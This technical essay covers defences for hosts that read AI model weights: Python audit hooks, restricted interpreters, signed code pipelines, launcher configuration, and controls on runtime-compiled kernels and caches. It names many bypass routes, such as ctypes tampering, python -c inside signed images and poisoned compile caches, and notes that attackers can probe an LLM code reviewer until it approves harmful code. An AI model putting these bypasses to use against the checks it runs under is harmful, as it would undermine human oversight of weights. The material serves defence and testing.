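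One process can contain several Python interpreters. Hooks added from Python also cover less than hooks added in C, because they apply only to the interpreter that added them, while C hooks apply to every interpreter in the process. *Add auditing hooks to subinterpreter module* (Heimes, 2021) shows this with a script that runs two shell commands. The hook, added from Python, reported the first command but not the second, which ran in a new interpreter inside the same process.

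Even hooks written in C run only when Python calls them. Native code can call the operating system directly to open a file or a connection without raising an audit event. It can also overwrite the memory that holds the hooks. The standard `ctypes` module lets a Python script do both, so Dower advises defenders to remove such modules completely or monitor them closely. Removing `ctypes` isn't practical for machine learning, because PyTorch uses it to load some of its libraries at start-up.

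PyTorch also makes the log harder to interpret, because much of its file handling and most of its traffic between machines happen in native code. An ordinary distributed job therefore sends large amounts of data without a matching `socket.connect` event, so an investigator can't treat a missing event as evidence that nothing left the host.

Dower accepted this limit in a 2024 exchange with the Linux developers, which Lutomirski (2024) quotes: "Once arbitrary code is running, all bets are off." The hooks can protect a process only if every piece of code, including native libraries, passes a check before it runs. Whoever approves the code has to make sure it doesn't turn off the later checks.

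### CPython's answer on the Linux check

The open hook is the obvious place to use `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`. In 2019, when the Linux proposal was still called `O_MAYEXEC`, Dower wrote that using it in `io.open_code` by default "might be a good opportunity in the future".

After Linux 6.14 came out, a user of Python's discussion forum posted *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, which proposed that Python check scripts and imports, and refuse `python -c` when the second flag is on. The maintainer who replied didn't think the change was "on the table currently", saying it would lead people to expect complete protection, which the project doesn't have the staff to promise. The maintainer suggested a modified build with audit hooks instead and offered to add any missing events.

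That is a reasonable position for a project with Python's resources, and CPython doesn't appear to have changed it since. An AI company that wants an enlightened Python therefore has to build its own and rebuild it for every security update.

The company could start from spython, a restricted launcher that Dower described in PEP 551 and published example code for. Official Python releases don't include it. Its first argument must be a script file, which rules out options such as `-c`. Before Python initialises, spython installs a logging hook that also blocks any further hooks. It opens only files that end in `.py`, so nobody can load altered bytecode, and it blocks the standard pickle lookup and `os.system`.

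*Auditing hooks and security transparency for CPython* (Dower and Heimes, 2019) demonstrates a Linux version of spython that checks file hashes. A tool stores the SHA-256 hash of each approved file in an extended attribute, which is metadata the file system keeps with the file. The open hook rejects any file whose contents don't match the stored hash, and any file on a `noexec` file system. In the demonstration, spython would not start because the stored hash of the standard module `os.py` was wrong, and it ran normally after an administrator stored the right one.

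Dower and Heimes list problems that the design leaves unsolved, including `LD_PRELOAD`, libraries that native code loads for itself, and the Linux file `/proc/self/mem`, which lets a process rewrite its own code. The hashes are also stored in ordinary extended attributes, which a file's owner can change, so Dower and Heimes suggested signing the hashes or moving them to a protected type of attribute. Container images can lose these attributes, so a training cluster that runs on containers would do better with one signed list of hashes for the whole image.

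Salaün's 2024 talk also points to a sample that adds an early form of the kernel check to spython. Neither version is a finished product.

### Three ways to restrict what researchers can run

A custom build along the lines of spython keeps the most of Python. PyTorch should work on it, but not with Dower's original rules:

- `torchrun`, PyTorch's launcher for distributed jobs, starts Python with the `-u` option, which spython would reject.
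- Python's multiprocessing module often starts its workers with `-c` and a short fixed command. The launcher has to allow that command and nothing else.
- Worker processes send each other tensors as pickles. Refusing every `pickle.find_class` event would stop them, so the hook needs a list of permitted names.
- Compiling every module from source adds time to each start. Approving the bytecode along with the image avoids this.

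Administrators must also remove the standard interpreter from the host and its allowlist. Conda environments usually contain their own copy of Python, and some debuggers and editors have one built in. These copies lack the hooks.

Another approach is to stop accepting Python from researchers on the weight-reading host and accept only job definitions in a small configuration language. A definition might give the dataset, the learning rate and the name of an approved model, and a reviewed Python program would turn it into a training run. PyTorch works unchanged because this program is ordinary Python. The language must have no way to name an arbitrary function, which excludes Hydra's `_target_` field, and the loader must treat YAML purely as data. This approach slows some research, because a new loss function has to wait for review, though researchers can still change the learning rate at once.

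Python compiled to WebAssembly gives much stronger isolation. WebAssembly is a portable instruction format whose programs have their own block of memory and can call only the functions that the surrounding program provides. A script can't open a file or a network connection unless it has been given a function for that. The protection comes from outside Python, so the objections to sandboxing CPython from within don't apply. But the standard PyTorch packages won't load, because they contain machine code for particular processors and accelerators. This option could suit a function that cleans text or scores a model's answers, but not training.

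For a host that trains models, the custom build and the configuration files work well together because the configuration files keep most new code off the host, and the build's hooks record what the approved code does.

### A sample policy

The policy below is for a custom build of Python 3.14 that runs training jobs. The noise figures are rough estimates for one process, and a team should replace them with its own counts.

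| Events | Action | Expected noise |
|---|---|---|
| `sys.addaudithook`, `setopencodehook` | Log, then end the process | None |
| `cpython.run_command`, `cpython.run_stdin` | Log, then end the process, except for the multiprocessing command | One per worker |
| `sys.remote_exec`, `cpython.remote_debugger_script` | Log, then end the process | None |
| `os.system` | Log, then refuse | None, once developers have changed old scripts |
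| `pickle.find_class` with an unlisted name | Log, then refuse | Dozens of new names in the first week, then very few |
| `ctypes.dlopen` from a writable folder | Log, then refuse | None, unless the job compiles code as it runs |
| `import`, `compile`, `exec` | Log | Thousands at start-up, then few |
| `subprocess.Popen`, `os.posix_spawn`, `_posixsubprocess.fork_exec` | Log | Tens |
| `socket.getaddrinfo`, `socket.connect` | Log | Tens; more with cloud storage |
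| `object.__setattr__` | Log | Hundreds at start-up |
| `open` | Log, but only count files in data folders | Up to thousands a second |
| `builtins.id`, `sys._getframe`, `time.sleep` | Ignore | Constant |

The third row covers a new feature in Python 3.14 that lets one process make another run a script. The `object.__setattr__` event can show that somebody is replacing parts of Python, including the import system, while it runs.

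The hook ends the process for the most serious events, because a script can catch an ordinary error and try something else. It should always write the log entry first. Dower warns that a team that aborts without logging will regret not knowing why its process disappeared. The system log should forward the entries to another machine.

Dower would log more than this policy does, since a seemingly harmless event may matter in a later investigation. That is good advice where storage allows, but a job that reads millions of small files could generate so many `open` events that other events become hard to find.

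The cost of the hooks depends on the same choices. With no hook attached, PEP 578's benchmarks mostly ran between 5% faster and 5% slower than before, which is close to noise. Dower didn't measure the cost with hooks attached. To get a first count, a team can add this to a job on a test host, although it will miss anything that happens before these lines run:

```python
import sys
from collections import Counter

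seen = Counter()
sys.addaudithook(lambda event, args: seen.update([event]))
```

Printing `seen.most_common()` at the end of the job shows which events dominate.

### Testing the restricted build

The team should run these tests on a copy of the training host with worthless weights, and read the results on the machine that receives the logs:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Start the standard Python, including any copy in a Conda environment | The allowlist refuses it |
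| Pass a `print` line with `-c`, then through a pipe | The custom build refuses both |
| Change one character in the main script, then in an imported module | The open hook refuses each file |
| Call `exec` on a harmless marker from an approved script | Runs, and the marker's text appears in the log |
| Load a pickle that names a harmless function not on the list | The hook refuses it and logs the name |
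| Add a second audit hook from a script | The process ends, and the log shows the attempt |
| Open a connection from an approved native library | No Python event; the firewall blocks or records it |
| Run a distributed job with several data workers, stop it and resume it | Finishes normally |

If the altered main script runs but the altered module doesn't, the launcher is probably opening the main script without the hook. If the native library's connection succeeds and no other log records it, the team has no control covering that route, and a stricter Python policy won't add one.

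## Signing and approving research code

A custom Python build or fapolicyd can refuse files that aren't on an approved list, but someone has to decide what goes on the list. An administrator can rely on the publisher's signature for a commercial program, whereas research code has no publisher and may change twenty times a day. A signing pipeline turns each approved version into a fixed, signed package, so a machine can refuse everything else.

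### From commit to running job

A typical pipeline has five steps:

1. A researcher commits a change to a shared repository. Git, the usual version-control system, identifies the commit by a hash.
2. A second person reads the change and approves it.
3. An automated build service fetches the approved commit and packages it with its dependencies, as a container image or another kind of code bundle.
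4. The service signs the bundle's hash, along with a statement of the commit and dependencies that went into it. This statement is called provenance.
5. When somebody launches a job, the cluster checks the signature and the provenance. It refuses the job if either is missing or wrong.

At its highest level for source code, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open specification for protecting software against tampering, requires two trusted people to agree to every change. According to SLSA's *Source*, their approval must cover the final revision, so an author who edits the code after approval needs approval again. Approval also applies only in one context, such as a single branch of a repository, so a colleague's approval on an experimental branch doesn't carry over to the branch that supplies weight-reading hosts.

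The build service needs a lock file that gives the exact version and hash of every dependency, and the build should fail if a download doesn't match. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes what can happen otherwise. In March 2026, an automated workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript library. The workflow referred to a component by a movable tag instead of a fixed commit hash and set no minimum age for new packages. OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably hadn't stolen the signing certificate, but it replaced the certificate anyway because anyone with a signing key can use it to approve any code.

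Requiring package versions to reach a minimum age before approval adds protection for little effort. The malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026 were public for a few hours at most, so a one-day wait would have kept them out. The team still needs a way to skip the wait for urgent security fixes.

The build service can also produce the signed list of file hashes that the open hook in a custom Python build needs. The cluster checks the bundle only at launch, so the job should run it from a read-only file system.

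### Google's check on Borg

The best-documented large system of this kind is Google's Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB). Borg runs Google's services and launches more than four billion containers a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). Google (2019) presented BAB as a way to reduce the risk from insiders. It is meant to stop any employee acting alone from accessing user data, whether that employee is malicious, careless or the victim of a stolen login.

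Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* sets out how it works. Each job runs under a service identity, which determines the data it can reach, and each service has a policy for the code that may use its identity. By default the policy has three requirements:

- Google can trace the container image back to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
- The code comes from a set place in Google's repository, which generally means that a second engineer has reviewed it.
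- The configuration has been through the same process, including command-line flags and arguments.

When somebody submits a job, Borg's central controller checks with BAB that the job meets the policy before starting it and issuing the credentials the job needs to prove its identity to other services. The check applies even to employees who have permission to launch that service. BAB rechecks running jobs at least once a day, because a policy may have changed since they started.

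Linking approval to credentials would suit model weights well. A team could release the decryption key only to a job that has passed the check, so a job that started without approval would have no decrypted weights to steal.

When Google's engineers import outside code, though, they check that the import is appropriate but often don't review every change the outside developers made. For a training job, that would leave most of PyTorch and its dependencies unreviewed. Google also says that "iterative development of machine learning code" doesn't lend itself to human review before deployment, and that it uses unspecified "alternative controls" there. BAB is therefore good evidence that a company can enforce signing and review on ordinary services at enormous scale, but much weaker evidence that the same process works for research.

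### Signed images in Kubernetes

Most organisations don't have Borg, but many use Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers that grew out of Google's experience with Borg. A user describes a job in a file called a pod specification. An admission controller can inspect the request before Kubernetes accepts it, and can refuse it.

Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* describes one such controller, which checks the signatures and signed statements attached to a container image. The controller also replaces a movable tag such as `latest` with the exact image it refers to, so nobody can swap in another image after the check. By default, it covers only namespaces (named sections of a cluster) with an opt-in label, so a team should make sure that every namespace with access to weights has the label, and that researchers can't remove it or create a namespace without it.

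Google sells a version of Binary Authorization for Kubernetes. Lees and Chuvakin describe a policy that requires separate signed statements, called attestations, from the build system, the vulnerability scanner and the testers, so an intruder who takes over the scanner still needs attestations from the other two.

An image check covers less than BAB's default policy. The pod specification can replace the image's default command, supply new arguments, set environment variables and attach folders from elsewhere. If a signed image contains Python, a user can change the command to `python -c` followed by any code, and the controller admits the job because the image's signature is still valid. Kubernetes also lets a user with the right permission open a shell inside a running container, which involves no new image. The team needs further admission rules for commands, variables and attached folders,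 and should withdraw the shell permission on hosts that read weights.

### Emergency overrides

Both of Google's systems let staff bypass the check in an emergency, such as an outage that needs an unreviewed fix. On Borg, a developer sets an emergency flag and must give a reason. BAB logs the job, the reason and a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service.

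On Google's Kubernetes service, the override is a label in the pod specification, according to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*. Google Cloud always records its use in the audit log, even if the image would have passed without it. The service also "fails open". If the policy check is unavailable or times out, the image may still start, and the log records that its compliance is unknown, according to Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE*.

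Letting code run when the check is down, and letting a label bypass the check, are sensible choices for a website, where an outage can do more harm than a few minutes of unreviewed code. They are poor choices for a host that reads model weights, because an intruder with a researcher's login could add the label, and an alert can arrive after the weights have been stolen. A training job can usually wait an hour, so the cluster should refuse jobs when the check is down, and a separate admission rule should reject the label.

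The check still needs an override, since the signing service may fail during a long run. The override could follow Anthropic's rule for staff who need access to weights. Under that rule, the employee logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason, a second person authorises the request, and the permission expires automatically. This would keep the two-person rule in place when the rest of the pipeline fails.

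### What a signature can claim

A signature shows that the holder of a key approved some exact bytes. The meaning of that approval depends on what the holder checked, and people often treat three different claims as one.

| Claim | Who can sign for it | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code came from our repository | Build service | Programs that an intruder brings from elsewhere | Anyone who can commit code; a malicious dependency |
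| A second person read it | Code-review system | An outsider with one stolen login; a lone insider | Two insiders working together; a well-disguised change |
| Somebody tested it for harm | Scanner or security reviewer | Known malware, known flaws, banned functions | Harmful code that the tests don't recognise |

If the cluster checks only that code came from the repository, an intruder who steals a researcher's login can commit a script that copies the weights, wait for the build service to sign it, and launch it. If the cluster also requires a second person to review the code, the intruder has to get the script past a colleague or steal another login. The same rule hinders a dishonest employee. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* gives the example of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, where a contractor with repository access redirected funds to themselves by committing code that two-person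 review could have caught.

The review system must count people rather than accounts, because an attacker may propose a change from one account and approve it from another. Coding agents make this harder. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so if an agent uploads a change under its own account, two humans have to review it. If the agent uses its operator's account, one other reviewer is formally enough, even if the operator has never read the code.

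Two honest reviewers can miss a bug that somebody planted to look like a mistake. SLSA's *Source integrity threats* puts both this threat and collusion outside the specification's scope, and describes two trusted people as only a "proxy" for what the software's producer intended.

An attack in May 2026 showed that provenance proves little by itself. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that attackers published 84 malicious versions of TanStack's JavaScript packages in six minutes. According to the security company Rapid7, they exploited a setting that ran outsiders' code in the project's automation, poisoned a cache that trusted builds also used, and took a login token from the build machine's memory. This let them publish under TanStack's real identity without modifying the project's publishing workflow. Snyk, another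 security company, counted 373 malicious versions across 169 packages in the wider attack, and said it was the first self-spreading attack on JavaScript's main package registry whose packages carried valid SLSA build attestations.

The attestations were accurate, because the packages did come from the named pipelines. A team can reduce this risk by giving release builds their own cache and machines. Google does something similar on Borg. A build step can run arbitrary code, so the build system keeps one build from influencing another.

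Separate keys for the three claims make the launch policy easier to understand. A cluster with no access to weights might accept the build service's signature alone, while a host that reads weights requires all three signatures. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had a build pipeline with signature verification, mandatory signed commits and extra reviews for some changes. It said the commit and review rules covered repositories with "model weights and security infrastructure", which may not include ordinary experiment code.

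### When a signed launcher becomes an interpreter

Signing is most likely to fail in research because of flexible launchers. Researchers want to try a new loss function or dataset without rebuilding anything, so somebody writes a general launcher that takes the new part as an argument. Once the launcher passes review and is signed, anyone who can set its arguments can run other code under its signature, just as they could with an approved copy of Python.

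Some launchers accept Python directly, such as a learning-rate expression that the program passes to `eval`. Others accept the path of a file to load. A launcher that accepts only the names of modules inside the signed bundle can still let an intruder run arbitrary code if they can choose both the module and its arguments. The bundle includes Python's standard library, whose `timeit` module runs any line of code it receives as an argument, so the intruder doesn't need to add a file.

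Take a signed training program that reads this configuration file:

```yaml
learning_rate: 0.0003
batch_size: 512
dataset: /data/web-text
start_from: /weights/run-41/step-9000
model: transformer_large
optimizer:
  _target_: torch.optim.AdamW
  weight_decay: 0.1
loss: "cross_entropy + 0.01 * z ** 2"
plugins: [/home/ana/metrics.py]
save_to: s3://results/run-42
```

If nobody signs or checks the file, several of its fields can undo the review of the program:

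| Field | What an intruder could do with it | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| `learning_rate`, `batch_size`, `weight_decay` | Spoil the run | Free, within a range of numbers |
| `dataset` | Supply a file that runs code when the loader opens it | Approved folders and data-only formats |
| `start_from` | Load a malicious checkpoint, or other weights | Approved checkpoints, identified by hash |
| `model` | Nothing, if the program only looks the name up in its own list | Fixed list of names |
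| `_target_` | Call almost any function in Python | Replace with a fixed list of names |
| `loss` | Run any code, if the program uses `eval` | Move into reviewed code |
| `plugins` | Load an unreviewed file | Remove; build plugins into the bundle |
| `save_to` | Send a checkpoint to an outside account | Let the cluster set it |

The fixed list for the optimiser takes only a few lines in the signed program:

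```python
OPTIMIZERS = {
    "adamw": torch.optim.AdamW,
    "sgd": torch.optim.SGD,
}
make_optimizer = OPTIMIZERS[config["optimizer"]]
```

The configuration can now contain the word `adamw`, with `weight_decay` as a separate number. Any name that isn't in the dictionary stops the program with an error. PyTorch's restricted checkpoint loader uses the same method.

The `save_to` field needs as much care as the fields that can run code. The reviewed program already saves checkpoints, so an intruder who controls the destination can steal the weights without running any unreviewed code.

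Google's default policy on Borg is stricter and requires review of all configuration. That would be tedious for a researcher who wants to compare fifty learning rates. A reasonable compromise is to let researchers change plain numbers within limits without review, and to have the launcher reject any field it doesn't recognise. All other configuration goes into the repository and is reviewed with the code. The launcher must also ignore environment variables that change what Python loads, such as `PYTHONPATH`, or an intruder could use them to bypass the configuration file.

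### Scripts, bundles or repository states

A team also has to choose how much code each signature covers.

| Unit | What the signature covers | Burden | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One script | A single file | A new signature for every edited file | Imports need their own signatures; old and new files can mix |
| One bundle | All the code and dependencies for a job | One build and one signature per version | Old bundles stay valid until somebody withdraws them |
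| One repository state | Every file in a commit | One approval, however many files | Leaves out outside packages; approves files the job doesn't need |

Script signatures work well for a few dozen administrative scripts, as on Windows. But a PyTorch job may import more than a thousand modules, and signing each file separately doesn't verify that the files belong together. An intruder could combine a current training script with an old helper file that has a known flaw, and every signature would still be valid.

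SLSA attestations apply to whole repository revisions, which makes approval simple. But a large repository may contain old debugging tools, test scripts and abandoned experiments, and an intruder can run any of them if the host accepts every file from an approved commit.

For weight-reading hosts, bundles are usually the best choice. Each bundle should contain only what one kind of job needs, and its provenance should name the commit so that an investigator can trace the running code back to its review. The host also needs to enforce a minimum bundle version or an expiry date. Otherwise, an intruder can launch an old bundle to exploit a bug that has since been fixed. BAB's daily recheck partly addresses this by finding jobs that no longer meet current policy.

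### Signing after machine checks alone

Human review takes time, so research teams will want a service that signs a change as soon as it passes automatic checks. The checks might confirm that the tests pass, every dependency has a hash, and the code doesn't call any banned functions.

Automatic signing leaves the team with a permanent copy of the exact code that ran and the name of the account that submitted it. An intruder can't bring in a script from outside without leaving a copy in the repository. This record makes an investigation much easier and may deter an employee who expects to be caught. The team can also withdraw a signature later.

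Automatic signing removes the need for a second person's approval, so a lone insider or someone with one stolen login can get code signed. The list of banned functions won't stop them for long, since Python code can usually reach the same function indirectly. They can also submit variations until one passes, so the signing service should limit repeated attempts and alert the security team to them.

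A language model may notice suspicious code that a simple scan misses. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially changes to less sensitive files and minor updates to already approved changes. This is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, but an attacker can test variations of harmful code against a model too, to find one it approves. A model's approval should therefore count as a test for harm, not as the second reader's approval.

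SLSA allows a "trusted robot" to merge changes without two reviewers, provided no single person can influence the robot's code. Its examples are narrow tools, such as a bot that moves code between repositories. A service that signs whatever a researcher writes is a much broader exception.

Automatic signatures are safest on machines that can't read the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a preliminary draft for the highest of RAND's five security levels, uses roughly this division. It places systems with direct access to protected weights in isolated zones called Weight Enclaves, and all code, including code for accelerators, must be tested and signed before it enters them. Code that hasn't passed full human review runs outside the enclaves on confined machines. The automatic signing service should therefore have its own key, and hosts that can read the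 weights should reject code signed with it.

### Introducing and testing the check

Lees and Chuvakin advise organisations to begin in dry-run mode, which logs the jobs that a policy would have blocked, then to require a signature from the build system, and to add scans and other approvals later. Google found that long monitoring left its operations staff fixing problems instead of preventing them, so its new projects now usually enforce the policy almost at once. An AI company could do the same on a new cluster that reads model weights, and use a longer dry run only on clusters that already have users.

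Once enforcement is on, the team should try to get harmless code past it, using a cluster with worthless weights:

| Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Launch an unsigned image | The cluster refuses it |
| Edit a change after approval, then build it | No review signature until somebody approves the new version |
| Approve a change from its author's second account | The review system refuses |
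| Launch a signed image with its command changed to `python -c` and a `print` line | The cluster refuses it |
| Put an unlisted function name in the configuration | The launcher stops with an error |
| Set `PYTHONPATH` to a folder with a replacement module | The cluster refuses it, or the original module loads |
| Launch a bundle that has only the automatic signature | The weight-reading host refuses it |
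| Launch an expired bundle | The cluster refuses it |
| Stop the signature-checking service, then launch an unsigned image | The cluster refuses it |
| Add the emergency label without a second person | The cluster refuses it and raises an alert |

If the changed command runs, the team is checking images but not jobs, so users can run any code they want in any signed image that contains Python.

The team should also pick ten recent jobs at random from the weight-reading hosts. For each one, somebody who didn't work on it should be able to find the commit, the author, the second reader, the dependency list and the full configuration, including every argument. A job with any of these missing ran code that the pipeline didn't fully control, and the team should find out how that job started before trusting the signatures on the other jobs.

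## Handling code compiled while the job runs

A signed bundle can hold every existing file that a training job reads, but not files created after it is signed. Many training and inference jobs compile new machine code after they start, because code made for one model, GPU and input size runs faster than general-purpose code. No reviewer has approved that code, and nobody could have added its hash to the allowlist in advance.

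Much of the speed gained by compiling comes from fusion. Without a compiler, PyTorch runs each operation as a separate GPU kernel (a function that runs on an accelerator), which reads its input from GPU memory and writes its result back. A compiler can merge several operations into one kernel and keep the intermediate numbers on the chip. It needs the researcher's model to do this, so PyTorch can't ship the merged code in advance.

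### What torch.compile does

A researcher turns on compilation with one line, `model = torch.compile(model)`. Nothing more happens until the model first receives data. PyTorch's *torch.compiler* (2023) names three main components, which do most of the following work:

1. TorchDynamo intercepts a Python function as it is about to run and traces it, recording its tensor operations as a graph. It also records guards, which are the conditions (such as the input's size) under which the graph is valid.
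2. In training, AOT Autograd adds the backward pass, the calculation that shows how to adjust the weights. The name stands for "ahead of time", but this still happens during the job.
3. TorchInductor turns the graph into source code, in Triton for GPUs and C++ for the processor. It also writes a Python file that calls the pieces in the right order.
4. Other compilers turn the source code into machine code.
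5. PyTorch saves the results in a cache, by default a folder under `/tmp`, and loads them into the running process.

On each later call, PyTorch checks the guards and compiles again if none of its existing versions fits.

### Triton, NVIDIA's compilers and JAX

Triton is a language and compiler for writing GPU kernels in a Python-like syntax. Researchers also write Triton kernels by hand, so a job can compile code with Triton even if torch.compile is off.

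According to Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025), Triton translates the source through three intermediate forms, then into PTX, NVIDIA's portable low-level language, and finally into a `.cubin` file of machine code for one kind of GPU. It saves the output of every stage on disk, in a folder named with a hash of the source, the Triton version, the type of GPU, the compiler options and certain environment variables, so changing any of them triggers a new compilation. Triton normally runs a separate program, `ptxas`, to turn the PTX into the `.cubin` file. Triton also generates a small CPU library, called a driver stub, that hands the finished GPU kernel to the driver. Building the stub normally requires a C compiler on the host.

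NVIDIA's run-time compiler, NVRTC, is a library that takes CUDA C++ source as text in memory and returns PTX or machine code without starting another program. When a program loads PTX, the graphics driver can also translate it into machine code, which lets old software run on a new GPU. The driver keeps a cache separate from PyTorch's. In the forum thread *Profiling torch.compile*, a developer who wanted to measure compilation from scratch had to turn off the driver's cache by setting `CUDA_CACHE_DISABLE=1`.

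JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch, uses a compiler called XLA. According to OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Architecture Overview*, XLA takes a program expressed in about 100 kinds of instruction, with fixed tensor sizes, and produces GPU kernels partly through PTX and partly through Triton. Because the sizes are fixed, a JAX job normally recompiles for each new input shape.

### What each control sees

Ordinary binary allowlisting hardly notices any of this. It sees the C compiler and `ptxas` start, and both are probably on the list. The conflict is with the stricter controls that a team adds to close the script gap:

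| Control | What it meets in a compiled job |
|---|---|
| Binary allowlist | Known compilers starting; no new programs |
| fapolicyd | Untrusted libraries and generated Python files, which it refuses |
| `noexec` on writable folders | Libraries that the process can't load from the cache |
| Python's open hook | Probably nothing, because PyTorch reads its generated file as text and passes it to `exec` |
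| Ban on writable memory becoming executable | Compilers that build processor code inside the process |
| Any of the above, for GPU kernels | Ordinary data on its way to the driver |

In the Linux training example, `/tmp` is mounted `noexec` to enforce the write-xor-execute rule for files. torch.compile puts its cache there by default, so a job could fail when it tries to load its first driver stub. Moving the cache to a folder that allows execution would let the job run, but it would break the rule because an intruder could also put a library there.

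A similar rule for memory lets a process write to a region or execute it, but not do both or switch from writing to executing. The `MemoryDenyWriteExecute` setting in systemd applies this rule to a service. It stops compilers that assemble processor code in memory, but not PyTorch's C++ route, where a separate compiler writes a library to disk for the process to load. A team therefore needs the file rule too. Neither rule covers the accelerator, which has its own memory and runs whatever code the driver gives it.

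### Counting the new files for one model

vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running language models. vLLM's *torch.compile integration* follows the compilation of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. vLLM splits the model at each attention operation, which leaves 17 pieces to compile. Fifteen of them are identical middle layers, so only three are distinct.

By default vLLM compiles these pieces for a variable number of tokens. An administrator can also ask for special versions for batches of exactly 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens. With the sizes fixed, PyTorch can autotune, which means compiling several candidate GPU kernels for the same operation and timing them. vLLM's log lists nine Triton candidates for one matrix multiplication, and this model has four different large multiplications in its layers. That gives a rough count for a first run:

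| What the job does | New artefacts | How the count arises |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles for any batch size | 3 generated Python files | 17 pieces, 3 of them distinct |
| Adds four fixed batch sizes | Up to 12 more | 3 pieces × 4 sizes |
| Autotunes the multiplications | About 144 GPU kernels | 4 multiplications × 4 sizes × 9 candidates |
| Saves every stage of each | About 1,000 files | 144 GPU kernels × 7 files |

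Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) lists the seven files for one cached GPU kernel. The count leaves out smaller GPU kernels and driver stubs, so the total is probably higher. Checking every file against a list of approved hashes would turn up about a thousand unknown files from a model that is tiny by current standards. Copying the hashes from a test run wouldn't reliably help, because autotuning depends on timing and may select a different kernel variant on the next run.

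Training in PyTorch usually produces fewer compiled versions. In PyTorch's *Dynamic Shapes* (2023), a function that receives four input sizes needs four versions if PyTorch treats every size as fixed, but one if it treats the size as variable. By default, PyTorch assumes fixed sizes at first, and when a size changes it compiles a second version that accepts other sizes.

Changing a number in the code can force a new compilation, just as changing a shape can. PyTorch's *Dealing with Recompilations* (2025) shows that this can happen each time a learning rate stored as an ordinary Python number changes. Wrapping the number in a tensor prevents this. By default, PyTorch compiles up to eight versions of a function and runs further cases uncompiled. This limits the number of new files, but a job may reach the limit hours after it started.

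vLLM's developers guarantee that compilation finishes before the program serves its first request. This is very helpful for security, because a team can allow compilation during start-up and treat any compiler activity afterwards as an incident. A training job has no such guarantee unless its developers fix the shapes and constants in advance.

### The cache as a way in

A compile cache saves time by letting a process run code that an earlier process left on disk. Anyone who can write to the cache can therefore supply code to the next job.

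Red Hat found that Triton selects a cached GPU kernel by matching its input types and arguments, with no further checks. The company calls the potential for outright exploitation "unclear" but expects crashes and corrupted results. That assessment seems right for GPU kernels alone. PyTorch's cache is more dangerous because it also holds Python files, which run on the CPU with all the permissions of the training job.

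Teams often share these caches. For SGLang, another program for running language models, the recommended practice is to copy the cache to each machine to avoid slow autotuning. PyTorch can also pack its caches into one portable file or keep compiled graphs in a shared Redis database. Ulgen says in *Compile Time Caching in torch.compile* that PyTorch checks whether the cached files match its own version, Triton's version and the GPU. Those checks prevent accidental mismatches but don't show who made the files, so anyone who can write to a shared cache can in effect run code on every host that reads it.

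Some environment variables can also change which code runs. `TRITON_KERNEL_OVERRIDE` makes Triton use replacement code from a folder, and `TRITON_CACHE_MANAGER` names a Python class for Triton to import. The launcher should set or clear both, as it does with `PYTHONPATH`.

### Compiling on a build machine

The cleanest solution is to compile the code before the job starts, on a machine that can't read the weights, and include the compiled code in the signed bundle. PyTorch has two tools for this.

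AOTInductor, the older tool, requires a developer to export the model as a complete graph, which it then compiles into a package containing a shared library. One package can cover a range of input shapes. PyTorch's *AOTInductor* (2025) gives an example that accepts any batch size from 1 to 1,024. The tool mainly suits inference, and the finished package can run from C++ without Python, which also removes the interpreter problem. Because the package can contain the model's weights, the build machine should compile the model with dummy weights and the host should load the real ones later.

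The newer tool, `aot_compile()`, works directly with torch.compile and keeps the result inside Python. It does all the work in advance, including Triton compilation and autotuning, and could be used for training because it supports the backward pass. But PyTorch's *Ahead-of-Time Compilation with torch.compile* describes it as experimental. It must capture the whole function as a single graph, and the result normally works only for the input shapes in the developer's example. A team with five input shapes would probably need five artefacts. The saved file can also include Python objects from around the function, so it needs the same care as a pickle checkpoint.

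The main drawback is delay, because each change to the model needs a new build and compilation can be slow. One user reported in the PyTorch forum thread *How to save torch.compile so we don't need to re-compile* that compiling a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took more than 15 minutes. TensorRT, NVIDIA's separate optimiser for inference, can take minutes to hours on large models. Such delays are tolerable for a training run lasting weeks, but not for a researcher who changes the loss function every half-hour.

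### Sharing a signed cache

A team can instead run the job once on a test host, collect and sign the cache, and mount it read-only on the hosts that read the weights. This requires fewer code changes than exporting the model.

Red Hat has published two experimental tools for this. The first adds signatures to Triton's cache. It checks the cached files when Triton looks up a GPU kernel and raises an error if they don't match their signatures. In Red Hat's demonstration, overwriting part of one cached file was enough to stop the program.

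The tool can't sign code while Triton is compiling it, so somebody has to copy and sign the files afterwards. Its sample configuration lets Triton compile anything missing from the signed cache, which a strict host would have to turn off. The tool also checks the files before other code loads them, so an intruder who can write to the folder could swap a file between the check and the load. The most serious weakness for a PyTorch user is that the tool acts only the first time Triton compiles something. PyTorch and vLLM then load the result from their own caches without any signature check.

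The second tool packages a whole cache as a container image, which a team can sign with Sigstore's Cosign. Signing the image covers PyTorch's generated Python files as well as the GPU kernels, so this tool is the better choice for most teams. Red Hat's *Skip the JITters* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on AMD GPUs started in 62 seconds with a prepared cache and 112 seconds without one.

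A job with a signed cache still creates some code at run time. PyTorch traces the Python functions again and builds new bytecode in memory even when every compiled piece is on disk. It will also try to compile if a new input shape appears. The team should remove the compilers from the host and decide beforehand whether a job that receives a new shape should stop or continue uncompiled. PyTorch's `set_stance` function can set either behavior once the job has warmed up.

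Triton saves `.tileIR` files instead of `.cubin` files when it uses a newer compiler backend from NVIDIA. A rule that signs or checks files by extension would miss them, so the signature should cover the whole folder.

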